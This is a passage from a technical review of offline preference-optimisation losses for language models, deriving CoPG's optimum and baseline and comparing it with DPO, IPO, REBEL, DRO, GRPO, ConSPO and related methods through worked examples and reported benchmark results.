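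The loss also handles the programs that pass different numbers of unit tests. Suppose the reward is the fraction of ten tests passed and beta is 0.1. The odds of a program that passes all ten should rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, against one that passes nine, and by a factor of about 22,000 against one that passes none. For two programs that both pass everything, the target for h is zero, so CoPG leaves the odds between them the same as under the reference.

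### Why an unrestricted policy reaches the optimum

The optimal policy π* satisfies R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The β log Z terms cancel in the difference between two responses' rewards, so π* brings the squared error to zero on every possible pair. Because the squared error is never negative, π* minimises it whatever pairs the dataset contains.

No other policy has zero error on every pair. If a policy π has zero error on every pair, its regularised reward is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so its implicit reward differs from R only by a constant for that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that exactly one policy has such an implicit reward, and that policy is π*.

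The second half of the proof needs the data to contain enough pairs. Flet-Berliac and colleagues ensure this with a shared-support condition, which requires the distributions that supply the two responses to give positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy. Every possible pair then appears eventually. The frequency of each pair doesn't affect the solution, because the errors for all pairs reach zero together.

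The condition is stronger than necessary, because it is enough for every two responses to be connected by a chain of pairs. If the dataset compares the first response with the second and the second with the third, the two targets (1 and 2 in the example) already fix the gap between the first and the third at 3. Without such chains, the responses split into separate connected groups, and a response that appears in no pair is its own group. The loss then determines the odds within each group but not how much probability each group gets.

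A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, so no finite dataset satisfies even the weaker condition. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a guarantee for finite data. They study the average squared error over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is twice the variance of the regularised reward. A policy with zero variance on the whole support is optimal. They prove that if the network can express π*, the policy that minimises this variance falls short of the optimal J by at most order 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The bound is multiplied by a constant that measures how well the data cover every policy the network can express, and such constants can be extremely large for long responses.

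The theory also assumes that the policy chooses every token. This holds for ordinary text, but a transcript from an agent that uses tools contains text the policy didn't write, such as search results. If those results vary at random, a lucky search can raise the reward without any change in the policy's choices. No policy can then make the regularised reward equal on all transcripts, and Cao and colleagues point out that π* is generally no longer a point where training would stop.

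### What the baseline has to be

Written out in full, CoPG's gradient looks like two policy-gradient updates. Let R_β(y) stand for the regularised reward of y. Then

∇L_CoPG = (R_β(y) − R_β(y′)) ∇log π(y|x) + (R_β(y′) − R_β(y)) ∇log π(y′|x)

Each response gets the standard policy-gradient update, with the regularised reward of the other response as its baseline. Flet-Berliac and colleagues call this a contrastive baseline.

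On off-policy data, ∇log π generally doesn't average to zero, so the baseline changes the expected update. For a policy with one free logit per response, the average of ∇log π has the entry μ(y) − π(y) for each response y, where μ is the distribution that produced the data. Lowering the baseline therefore adds a proportional pull towards the data, and raising it adds a push away. Marek and Ryabinin's drift is an example of this effect.

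So off-policy training needs a baseline that leaves the optimal policy π* unchanged. At π*, every response has a regularised reward of β log Z, so a baseline of β log Z makes every update zero, regardless of which responses the dataset contains. The contrastive baseline is the regularised reward of the other response in the pair, so at π* it equals β log Z exactly, without any sum over all possible texts. Earlier in training, it is only a noisy estimate of β log Z.

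For rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference and a beta of 0.5, β log Z is about 2.13. The usual value baseline, the expected reward of the policy, is about 2.32 at the optimum. The difference of 0.19 is the KL penalty. (A value network trained to predict the regularised reward, with the KL penalty included, would arrive at 2.13.)

The average reward in the data is also wrong. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, considers the case where the reference policy itself produced the data, and shows that

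β log Z = (average reward) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*)

In the example the average reward under the uniform reference is 1.83, and the missing KL term is 0.29.

Cao and colleagues prove that there are few alternatives among off-policy updates that multiply the gradient for each response by a weight and an advantage, with a baseline that depends only on the prompt. If such an update with a KL penalty leaves π* unchanged, then at π* either the weight is proportional to the importance ratio for the whole response, or the baseline equals β log Z. Without a KL penalty, only the importance ratio works. Because importance ratios are unstable for long responses, the β log Z baseline is the practical choice for language models.

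### How much damage a wrong baseline does

The size of the error depends on the data. Suppose a dataset contains the best, middle and worst of the three responses in proportions of 10%, 20% and 70%. With one free logit per response, we can calculate exactly where each version of the off-policy update converges. All four versions below include the KL penalty and differ only in the baseline.

| Baseline | Its value at the end | Final policy | J |
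|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.22, 0.32, 0.46) | 1.62 |
| Average reward in the file | 1.35 | (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) | 2.02 |
| Expected reward of the policy | 2.39 | (0.81, 0.16, 0.02) | 2.11 |
| Contrastive (CoPG) | 2.13 | (0.71, 0.26, 0.04) | 2.13 |

With no baseline, training pushes up every response in the file, and it pushes up the worst one most often because that one is the most common. The worst response ends up with the highest probability, and J falls below the untrained reference's 1.83. The average reward is still too low as a baseline, and it leaves the middle response slightly more probable than the best one. The policy's expected reward is too high as a baseline, so training pushes the policy away from the common responses and gives the rare best one too much probability. This error does little harm in this file because it favours the best response.

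Flet-Berliac and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the same three-response problem. They sampled 10,000 pairs from distributions that heavily favoured the worst response, and trained a policy with each method. CoPG reached the optimal policy, but policy gradient without a baseline, policy gradient with a value baseline, and IPO did not. IPO failed for a different reason from the other two, which is that it fits win rates instead of rewards.

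This experiment tests the algebra more than it provides evidence about language models, because ten thousand pairs cover the three responses many times over and the policy could represent any distribution over them. But it shows that the baseline matters even when data are plentiful, which people used to on-policy training can easily miss.

Dropping the KL penalty makes the result worse. With the average reward as the baseline, the logits of the three responses on the same file change at constant rates of 0.115, 0.13 and −0.245. The middle response's logit grows faster than the best one's, so its probability approaches 1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) warns that methods using a group's average reward as the baseline can converge to a suboptimal policy when the data are poor and nothing bounds the updates.

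Negative rewards cause a further problem for the plain update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers rewards of +1 and −1 with no penalty or baseline. The objective then rises without limit as the probability of any single bad response in the data goes to zero, so training can keep improving the objective without making any good response more likely. On-policy training limits this effect because the policy stops sampling a response once it becomes unlikely, but training on a fixed dataset keeps using that response. CoPG limits the effect with the term βh, which makes the target gap finite.

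A baseline that is slightly too low can still help when the data cover only some of the responses. Cao and colleagues note that lowering it by a constant δ is equivalent to adding δ times the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the responses in the dataset, which discourages the policy from drifting towards unscored responses. They prove that if δ shrinks like 1/√n, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. With the lower baseline, π* is only approximately a stationary point. The proof also assumes that the policy class contains the normalised geometric mixture of any two of its members, which may not be true of a real network.

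### Policy gradient and IPO as special cases

If both responses in a pair are sampled independently from the current policy, each one's regularised reward serves as a baseline for the other. The expected CoPG gradient is then exactly 2∇J, so CoPG is a policy-gradient method. Its gradient equals that of two-sample leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), up to a constant factor. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average regularised reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

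The equivalence also holds for larger groups. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's language model, gives a version of the loss for k responses to the same prompt:

(1/(k − 1)) Σ (R_β(yᵢ) − R_β(yⱼ))²

Training minimises the sum over all pairs in the group. Each of the k responses appears in k − 1 pairs, so its baseline becomes the average regularised reward of the other responses, as in RLOO. A prompt with only one response has no pairs, so it contributes nothing to the sum.

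After the first gradient step, the samples come from a slightly older policy, and the CoPG gradient is no longer 2∇J. The policy gradient would need importance ratios to remain correct, but CoPG with an unrestricted policy doesn't, because its squared error still has its minimum at π*. The same training run can therefore mix fresh samples with old ones, or with a file of human-written text, because pairs from different sources all have the same target as long as the reference policy and the rewards stay fixed.

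IPO is a special case of CoPG in which the reward takes only two values. If the chosen response in each pair gets a reward of +1/4 and the rejected one gets −1/4, ΔR is 1/2 and the squared error is smallest at h = 1/(2β), which is IPO's target. This reward depends on the response's label in each pair, so the same response can get +1/4 in one pair and −1/4 in another. Averaged over many labels for the same pair, ΔR equals the win probability minus one half, so it can never exceed 1/2. CoPG instead uses the actual difference between the two responses' scores.

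DPO isn't a special case of CoPG, because its loss is logistic. REBEL is more closely related, since it also regresses the difference in rewards on the change in log-probabilities. In the form given by *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), REBEL samples each pair from the current policy and measures the change from that policy, whereas CoPG measures it from a fixed reference and accepts pairs from any source.

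### A limited policy can still go the wrong way

The analysis so far relies on a policy that can bring all the errors to zero at once. When the network can't express π*, CoPG's solution depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, as DPO's does.

The one-parameter policy from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* illustrates this. Its three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0 and should make θ negative to favour the response with reward 2.

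The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. Let n₁₃, n₂₃ and n₁₂ be the shares of the dataset that compare the first and third responses, the second and third, and the first and second. CoPG minimises

n₁₃(1 − βθ)² + n₂₃(2 + βθ)² + n₁₂(1 + 2βθ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

βθ = (n₁₃ − 2(n₁₂ + n₂₃)) / (n₁₃ + n₂₃ + 4n₁₂)

The denominator is always positive, so θ has the wrong sign whenever n₁₃ is more than twice n₁₂ + n₂₃, that is, when pairs of the first and third responses make up more than two thirds of the dataset. In that case the first update also moves θ in the wrong direction, because the derivative at θ = 0 has the same numerator.

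With 50 pairs of the first and third responses and five of each other kind, as before, CoPG gives βθ = 30/75 = 0.40. This matches DPO's value to two decimal places, even though every score is exact. If β is 0.1, then θ is 4, and the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 0.03%.

As with DPO, this happens because the loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, whereas J weights each response by how often the policy would produce it.

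Zhang describes how the least-squares fit generally differs from the objective J when the data are sampled from the reference policy. With the exact normaliser, the fit minimises the average of (log(π/π*))² over the data, whereas optimising J minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Both quantities are zero at π*, so they have the same minimum if the network can express π*, but their minima can differ if it cannot. For each sampled response, the two gradients differ by the factor π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), an importance ratio. CoPG avoids importance ratios, so a network that cannot express π* may not reach the policy that optimises J.

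Sampling from the policy fixes the direction. At θ = 0 the policy is uniform, so two independent samples produce the three kinds of pair equally often. The numerator is then negative and the first update lowers θ, as it should. What happens next depends on whether the data stay fixed. If the developer keeps the original uniform sample and trains to the minimum of the loss, βθ ends at −0.5. If the developer draws new pairs from the policy after every step, CoPG follows the gradient of J instead:

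| CoPG's data, with beta at 1 | Final θ | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed file, counts 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Fixed file, all pairs equally common | −0.50 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| New pairs from the current policy | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

The last row is the best that this policy can do. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, online DPO could not reach the best result available to its policy because its logistic loss distorted the reward differences, which CoPG's squared loss does not do.

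A developer with only a fixed file could rebalance it by removing 45 of the 50 pairs that compare the first and third responses, which would make all three kinds of pair equally common and correct the sign of θ. The developer could use the scores to tell when a file consists mostly of comparisons between mediocre and bad responses. However, in a real network nobody knows in advance which pairs conflict, and removing pairs discards information. As with DPO, it is unclear how often such a severe conflict arises in a network with billions of weights.

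### The scores have to deserve the trust

CoPG uses the scores as given. If they contain random noise, as when a program passes a flaky test on some runs and fails it on others, the squared error is still smallest at each response's average reward, which is what J uses. The noise averages out with enough repeated scores, or with a network that combines information from similar responses.

Consistent errors in a reward model's scores don't average out during training. If a response's score is too high by e, the optimal policy for those scores multiplies its odds against correctly scored responses by exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 makes the response about 20 times too likely relative to them. Flet-Berliac and colleagues avoid this problem in their language-model experiment by treating their imperfect reward model as the ground truth. That is reasonable for testing an optimiser, but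 it doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained model's responses.

Reinforcement learning on the same reward model has the same optimum and so inherits the same errors, though the two methods may encounter different ones during training. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses, and if one gets an undeserved high score, the policy learns to produce more like it. Offline CoPG trains only on responses already in the dataset, so it has fewer chances to exploit an error in the scores. But if the policy starts to favour a kind of response that hasn't been scored, nothing in the dataset will correct it.

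## Other losses that train on scores

CoPG is one of several losses that train a policy on scores, and most of them start from the same equation. Write ℓ(y) for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so that a response's implicit reward is βℓ(y) and the gap h between two responses is ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). At the optimal policy, every response to a prompt satisfies

R(x, y) − βℓ(y) = β log Z(x)

The right-hand side of this equation includes Z, a sum over every possible text, which developers can't compute directly. If they knew Z, ordinary regression could fit the equation one response at a time. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the unknown Z.

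### Subtracting one response from another

CoPG cancels β log Z by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. It wasn't the first method to do this. A month earlier, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, had proposed minimising

(ΔR − βh)²

which is CoPG's loss up to a constant and a change of sign. They also prove that an unrestricted policy reaches π* if the data cover every pair of responses.

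Fisch and colleagues, though, start from preference data rather than scores. They fit an explicit reward model to the preferences, score every response once, and train the policy to reproduce the score differences between responses. The policy generates no responses during training, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy.

Training a reward model first helps even though it learns from the same labels that DPO would use. Part of the reason is the one Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give for RLHF. Developers stop or regularise the reward model's training, which keeps its scores, and therefore the policy's targets, finite.

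Scores also make the targets for different pairs consistent. Suppose a dataset ranks A above B and B above C, and IPO's target gap for each pair is t. The fitted gap between A and C is then 2t. If the developer adds a comparison of A with C and A wins, the target for that pair is also t, and the best compromise shrinks the gap between A and C to 4t/3. The extra label therefore brings the best and worst responses closer together, even though it agrees with the existing ranking. With score differences as targets, the target for A and C is the sum of the other two, so adding the pair doesn't change the fitted gaps.

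To test reward distillation, Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on preferences between Reddit summaries and relabelled the data with it. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO on the oracle's score in the sets where the shorter summary won at least half the time, contrary to the oracle's tendency to prefer longer summaries. The best variant on those sets used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. On ordinary helpfulness data, a distilled model beat the starting model 65.6% of the time, only slightly more often than DPO did (64.2%).

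REBEL uses almost the same loss inside a reinforcement-learning loop. In each round, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, sample one response from the current policy π_t and a second from either π_t or a fixed dataset, then minimise

(ΔR − h_t/η)²

Here h_t is the change in the log-probability gap since the start of the round, and η sets the size of the step. A perfect fit gives π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(ηR), and T perfect rounds give

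π_T ∝ π_0 exp(TηR)

This is the optimal policy for a KL weight of 1/(Tη), so the effective penalty falls with every round. For the three responses with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform starting policy and η = 0.5, REBEL reaches the optimum for a beta of 0.5 after four rounds, with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. After 20 rounds, the top response has over 99%. To stop at π* for a particular beta, a developer can subtract β log(π_t/π_ref) from the reward in each round. The target is then zero for every pair once the policy reaches π*.

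Gao and colleagues prove that the best policy from T rounds falls short of any comparison policy's expected reward by at most order √(1/T) + √(Cε). ε is the average squared error on the sampled pairs, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies the second response. The guarantee is therefore weaker when that distribution covers the comparison policy poorly.

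Gao and colleagues' most useful experiment replaced REBEL's squared loss with DPO's and kept the rest of the loop, so that each reward difference became a label showing only which response scored higher. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, they report that REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time as judged by GPT-4, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for the DPO version. REBEL's lead on the reward model's score, which training optimised, was much smaller (2.44 to 2.37 for both), and its KL divergence was slightly higher. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL and DPO on identical response pairs. After one round, REBEL led by 48.3% to 44.9% on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate, but only by 34.5% to 34.0% on Arena-Hard.

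### Soft labels for DPO

The squared loss is not the only way to convey the size of a reward difference. DPO's logistic loss can do it too if the developer replaces the hard label with the probability p = σ(ΔR):

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

This loss is smallest when βh = ΔR, as with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, so an unrestricted policy with enough data reaches π*. The label is 0.82 for rewards of 2.5 and 1, and 0.5025 for rewards of 2.5 and 2.49. Ordinary DPO can't use the scores because its hard labels discard the size of the reward difference before training starts.

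The logistic loss still has two practical drawbacks. Its curvature at the minimum is β²p(1 − p), so it is about 5,500 times flatter for a reward difference of 10 than for a tie, and training will fit that difference very slowly. In 16-bit arithmetic, σ(10) also rounds to 1, which turns the soft label back into a hard one. A developer can avoid both problems by dividing the rewards and β by the same constant, which leaves the target for h, ΔR/β, unchanged.

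Soft-label DPO can settle on a poor policy when the policy is limited. Its gradient equals the expected gradient of online DPO under Bradley–Terry labels, so it fails in the same way as online DPO in the example from Shi and colleagues with rewards of 12, 12 and 0.

### Learning or sampling the constant

Differencing needs two scored responses to the same prompt. User feedback often comes as one response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so there is nothing to subtract. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, handle this case by training a second network V(x) to stand in for β log Z(x). Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

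½(R(x, y) − V(x) − βℓ(y))²

over the policy and V together. If the loss is zero everywhere, the policy must equal π_ref exp((R − V)/β). Its probabilities sum to one only if V = β log Z, so the policy must be π*. The proof again needs the data to cover every response that the reference can produce.

Having one response per prompt falls far short of that condition. With a single response y to each prompt, the loss is also exactly zero when V(x) = R(x, y) and the policy equals the reference. V then accounts for all the reward, and the policy has learned nothing. This outcome is less likely when V is a network of limited flexibility, because its only input is the prompt, so it has to predict a typical value for similar prompts and leave the remainder to the policy. The published experiments don't fully test this, because they used UltraFeedback, where several scored responses can share a prompt.

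When a prompt has many responses, the best V for a given policy is the average of R − βℓ over the data. Substituting this average into the loss leaves half the variance of the regularised reward, so DRO with a perfectly fitted V is CoPG in another form.

An imperfect V matters in proportion to how far the policy has moved from the source of the data. Richemond and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any response differs from its optimal value by at most

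(2/β) max |(V^π − V)(1 − π/μ)|

where V^π is the best V for the trained policy and μ is the distribution that produced the data. If π equals μ, the error disappears, which is the familiar result that a baseline can't bias an on-policy gradient. At a beta of 0.1 the multiplier in front is 20, so a badly fitted V can do real harm on a fixed file.

DRO's responses beat those of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one, as judged by PaLM 2. KTO also trains on single responses, but it needs each one marked good or bad. Richemond and colleagues marked a response good if its score was above the batch average, so part of DRO's lead may come from training on the actual scores. Keeping the value network separate made a large difference. In shorter runs, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time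 with two networks and 55.5% with one shared network.

Another option is to estimate β log Z from samples, because Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's own responses. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, draw N reference responses to each prompt before training and compute

V̂(x) = β log[(1/N) Σ exp(R(x, yᵢ)/β)]

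A*-PO then generates one new response per prompt from the current policy at each step and minimises (R − V̂ − βℓ)². It needs neither a value network nor a group of new responses for each prompt.

The estimate is poor when success is rare. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and beta is 0.5, the true constant is 0.25. There is a 43% chance that all eight samples fail, and V̂ is then 0. The algorithm includes an option to drop such prompts, and its performance guarantee assumes that the reference's success rate is bounded away from zero.

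More surprisingly, the experiments depart from the theory by using a beta of 0.5 to compute V̂ and a beta of 0.001 in the regression. For the same problem, the correct constant for a beta of 0.001 is about 0.998, so a V̂ of 0.25 is far too low. This would be a serious problem on a fixed dataset. The regression targets would be a log-probability increase of 750 on every correct answer and a decrease of 250 on every wrong one, which can't both be met because probabilities must sum to one.

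A*-PO can use an estimated constant, V̂, because it samples responses from the current policy. V̂ then drops out of the expected gradient, leaving a multiple of the ordinary policy gradient for J at the smaller beta. The regression therefore acts as a policy-gradient method with a precomputed baseline that takes little compute. A*-PO's success is good evidence for the baseline, but provides little evidence about whether regression on an estimated constant would work offline.

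On competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Brantley and colleagues report that their method reached 76.2% on MATH500 after 11 hours of training. PPO reached 74.4% and GRPO 73.2%, each after about 20 hours, and REBEL reached 74.6% after 14.7 hours. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the methods were about equally accurate, and their method's advantage was mostly in training time.

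### Comparing several responses at once

Datasets such as UltraFeedback have four scored responses to each prompt. The usual way to run DPO on them is to pair the best response with a random other one, which wastes two responses and all the scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turn the whole set into a classification problem instead. For K responses, their InfoNCA loss is

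−Σ wᵢ log qᵢ

where wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/α)/Σ exp(Rⱼ/α) and qᵢ = exp(βℓᵢ)/Σ exp(βℓⱼ)

The scores determine the weights w, which are soft labels, and q is the policy's prediction of them. The loss is smallest when q equals w, which requires ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/(αβ) for every pair. The unknown constant cancels in the division, as it does in a difference, and the policy is then optimal for a KL weight of αβ.

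With two responses and α = 1, InfoNCA is the soft-label DPO loss. Chen and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the label becomes hard and the loss becomes ordinary DPO. The KL weight αβ also approaches zero, which is another way to see why DPO with hard labels ignores the KL penalty.

InfoNCA only fixes relative probabilities, so the best response in a set can still lose probability during training. The companion method, NCA, gives each response a target of its own:

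−Σ [wᵢ log σ(βℓᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−βℓᵢ)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives βℓᵢ = log(Kwᵢ), which is Rᵢ/α minus the logarithm of the average of exp(Rⱼ/α) over the set. NCA therefore estimates the constant with the same formula as A*-PO, but from the responses in the dataset. The best of the K responses scores at least as well as this average, so its target probability is never below its reference probability.

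The estimate is right only if the responses come from the reference policy and K is large. Suppose a file contains the responses with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1 in proportions of 10%, 20% and 70%, the reference is uniform, and the KL weight is 0.5. The formula gives 1.72, but the true constant is 2.13. The policy can't meet all three targets, because its probabilities would then add up to 227%. UltraFeedback's responses come from a variety of models, so estimates based on them are presumably off as well. Protecting the best response in the set is also a mistake in cases like Song and colleagues' example, where a much better response is outside the set.

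Both methods beat DPO on the chat benchmark MT-Bench when used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. DPO trained on all six pairs from each set of four responses reached only 7.38, so the extra responses alone don't explain InfoNCA's lead. NCA was the better choice for reasoning, where the preferred response is often the correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that, on a set of pairwise reasoning data, DPO lowered a larger Mistral model's average from 56.3% to 50.1%, while NCA raised it to 57.9%. Those data had only hard labels, so this result bears on protecting the preferred response, not on using scores.

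### Policy gradients with filtered or truncated weights

Some offline methods make no attempt to find β log Z. They keep the form of the policy gradient and control which responses contribute to it. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) introduced A-LoL, which uses the reference model's estimated value V_ref(x) as a baseline and discards every response that scores below it. The update for each remaining response is

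w (R(x, y) − V_ref(x)) ∇log π(y|x)

where w is an importance weight that the method's four variants treat differently. In a test on Reddit replies, this filter discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. Models trained on what was left of the downvoted replies came close to those trained on the upvoted ones.

The filter makes training stable, but the result depends on the data. With w = 1, the usual three responses and a uniform reference, the reference's value is 1.83. The filter removes the worst response, and the other two have advantages of 0.67 and 0.17. If the file contains all three equally often, an unrestricted policy ends at 80%, 20% and 0%. With the 10%, 20% and 70% file, it ends at 67%, 33% and 0%. Neither result is π*, which doesn't depend on the file.

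*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that discarding bad responses wastes information. Its method, TOPR, treats the two kinds of response differently:

- If R ≥ 0, the update is R ∇log π(y|x).
- If R < 0, the update is min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1) R ∇log π(y|x).

TOPR gives good responses full weight even when the policy has become very unlikely to produce them, so the policy can relearn them. The weight on a bad response shrinks as its probability falls, which stops training from pushing that probability down forever. The developer must know μ(y|x), so TOPR suits a model's own earlier samples better than text from unknown sources. TOPR also has no KL penalty, so its target is not π*.

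In tests with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, plain off-policy REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did better than both but stayed well behind TOPR. Removing the wrong answers from the data kept training stable but clearly lowered accuracy. The comparison left out CoPG on the grounds that it resembles DPO and IPO. This is unfortunate because CoPG also uses negative examples without letting their influence grow indefinitely.

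The most interesting result concerns the baseline. With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting a baseline c gives correct answers a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of 1 + c. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, their share of the total weight is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

TOPR's accuracy peaked when this share was 10% to 20%, whether the file contained 10% or 50% correct answers. The usual baseline is the average reward, 2p − 1, which always gives a share of exactly 50% in the formula. When half the file's answers are correct, the average reward is zero, but a 20% share requires a baseline of 0.6. So in these experiments the average was too low a baseline, and the best training signal came mostly from incorrect answers. This empirical finding covers two mathematics datasets and one family of models. It concerns accuracy without a KL penalty, so it doesn't conflict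 with the proof that β log Z is the right baseline for reaching π*.

A follow-up experiment used the same idea to choose data. For each problem, it kept only the first correct answer from 64 attempts and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds, accuracy on the easier dataset was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

### Group averages and the 2026 contrastive method

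GRPO's group average looks very like a contrastive baseline. The algorithm samples G responses to a prompt and gives each one the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

Leaving aside the division, the group's update is a sum over pairs:

Σ (Rᵢ − mean) ∇log π(yᵢ|x) = (1/2G) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)[∇log π(yᵢ|x) − ∇log π(yⱼ|x)]

This is CoPG's gradient without the KL term, which GRPO adds separately instead of including in the baseline. Leaving it out of the baseline makes little difference when samples are nearly on-policy, as GRPO needs them to be, but it would bias training on previously collected samples.

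Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect on what GRPO optimises. With two responses per prompt, any two different scores become +1 and −1, so GRPO discards the size of the difference, just as a ranking does. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the scores but not their overall scale. For a reward of 0 or 1, the gap between a right and a wrong answer becomes 2 on a problem the model solves half the time, and about 10 on one it solves 1% of the time. With a fixed KL weight, GRPO therefore lets the model move further from the reference on very hard and very easy problems, and its optimum is generally not π* for the original reward.

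*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective for right-or-wrong rewards as √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect responses. Here p is the fraction of responses that are correct, and a response's score is its average clipped token ratio. The paper objects that these ratios aren't the likelihoods that govern generation, and that every correct response in a group gets the same weight, however far ahead of the incorrect ones it already is.

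The paper's alternative, ConSPO, uses the average log-probability per token, s(y), and compares each correct response i with all the wrong ones j. It maximises the average over correct responses of

τ log [exp((sᵢ − m)/τ) / (exp((sᵢ − m)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ))]

The loss pushes the most probable wrong responses down the most, and the temperature τ controls how sharply it concentrates on them. It pushes a correct response up less when that response is already much more probable than the wrong ones. The margin m grows slowly from zero during training.

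ConSPO differs greatly from the equation at the start of this section. Its scores contain no reference policy, and it uses only whether each answer is right, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer that passes nine tests from one that passes none. As with DPO's hard labels, the objective keeps rising as the score gap widens, and only fresh samples and a finite training run limit the gap.

ConSPO nevertheless beat GRPO in every reported average. On average across seven mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% with ConSPO, 40.0% with GRPO and 42.8% with the best of six other methods. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with ConSPO and 55.1% with GRPO.

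However, the stated explanation for these gains is doubtful. The experiments set τ to 10, but average log-probabilities per token typically differ by less than 1. If two wrong answers differ by 0.5, the loss pushes the more probable one only 5% harder, so it hardly distinguishes between them. The final margin of 0.01 changes the odds inside the loss by only 0.1%.

ConSPO does change how much weight each problem gets. In a group of eight answers, its total push on the correct side is about 0.88 when one answer is correct and about 0.5 when seven are. GRPO's factor is 0.33 in both cases. When *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* replaced the contrastive loss with GRPO's linear difference, the average fell from 44.4% to 42.7%. Losing the extra weight on hard problems could account for much of that drop.

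The table compares the methods for an unrestricted policy and data that cover every response.

| Method | Data needed | Uses score sizes? | Is the optimum π*? | Fresh samples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | Scored pairs from any source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft-label DPO | Scored pairs from any source | Yes | Yes | No |
| REBEL | Scored pairs, at least one response from the current policy | Yes | Only with the KL penalty inside the reward | Yes |
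| DRO | Single scored responses | Yes | Yes | No |
| A*-PO | Scored reference samples, then one new response per prompt | Yes | Yes, for the beta in the regression | Yes |
| InfoNCA | Several scored responses per prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| NCA | Many scored reference samples per prompt | Yes | Yes, as their number grows | No |
| A-LoL | Scored responses and a value estimate | Yes | No | No |
| TOPR | Scored responses with known sampling probabilities | Yes | No | No |
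| GRPO | Groups of new scored responses | Only relative to the group | Generally not | Yes |
| ConSPO | Groups of new responses marked right or wrong | No | No | Yes |

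## Experiments with a known reward: rankings, scores and reinforcement learning compared

The proofs show that rankings can lose information, but not how much reward a real language model loses by training on them. Researchers can measure this by choosing a reward in advance, using it to train a model with each method, and scoring the trained models' responses with the same reward. Few of these experiments change only one thing at a time. Two methods can differ in their labels (rankings or scores), their loss function, and how recently the model being trained generated the responses it trains on. Often they also use different reference policies.

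### CoPG on Reddit summaries

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested CoPG on a summarisation task in 2024. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference. They treated their reward model, which agreed with 72.8% of held-out human choices, as the true reward. CoPG received the scores of both summaries in each pair. For DPO and IPO, they replaced the human labels with the reward model's ranking, so the higher-scoring summary always counted as chosen.

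Each method made two passes over the pairs at six values of beta. Every 50 steps, the policy summarised 128 held-out posts and the reward model scored the summaries. CoPG worked well with betas from 0.03 to 0.1 and best at 0.06. At lower values the reward dropped during training, although the validation loss showed no sign of overfitting.

The final comparison used each method's best beta (0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO) and 1,024 held-out posts. CoPG's reward was the highest throughout training and rose fastest. IPO came second and DPO last.

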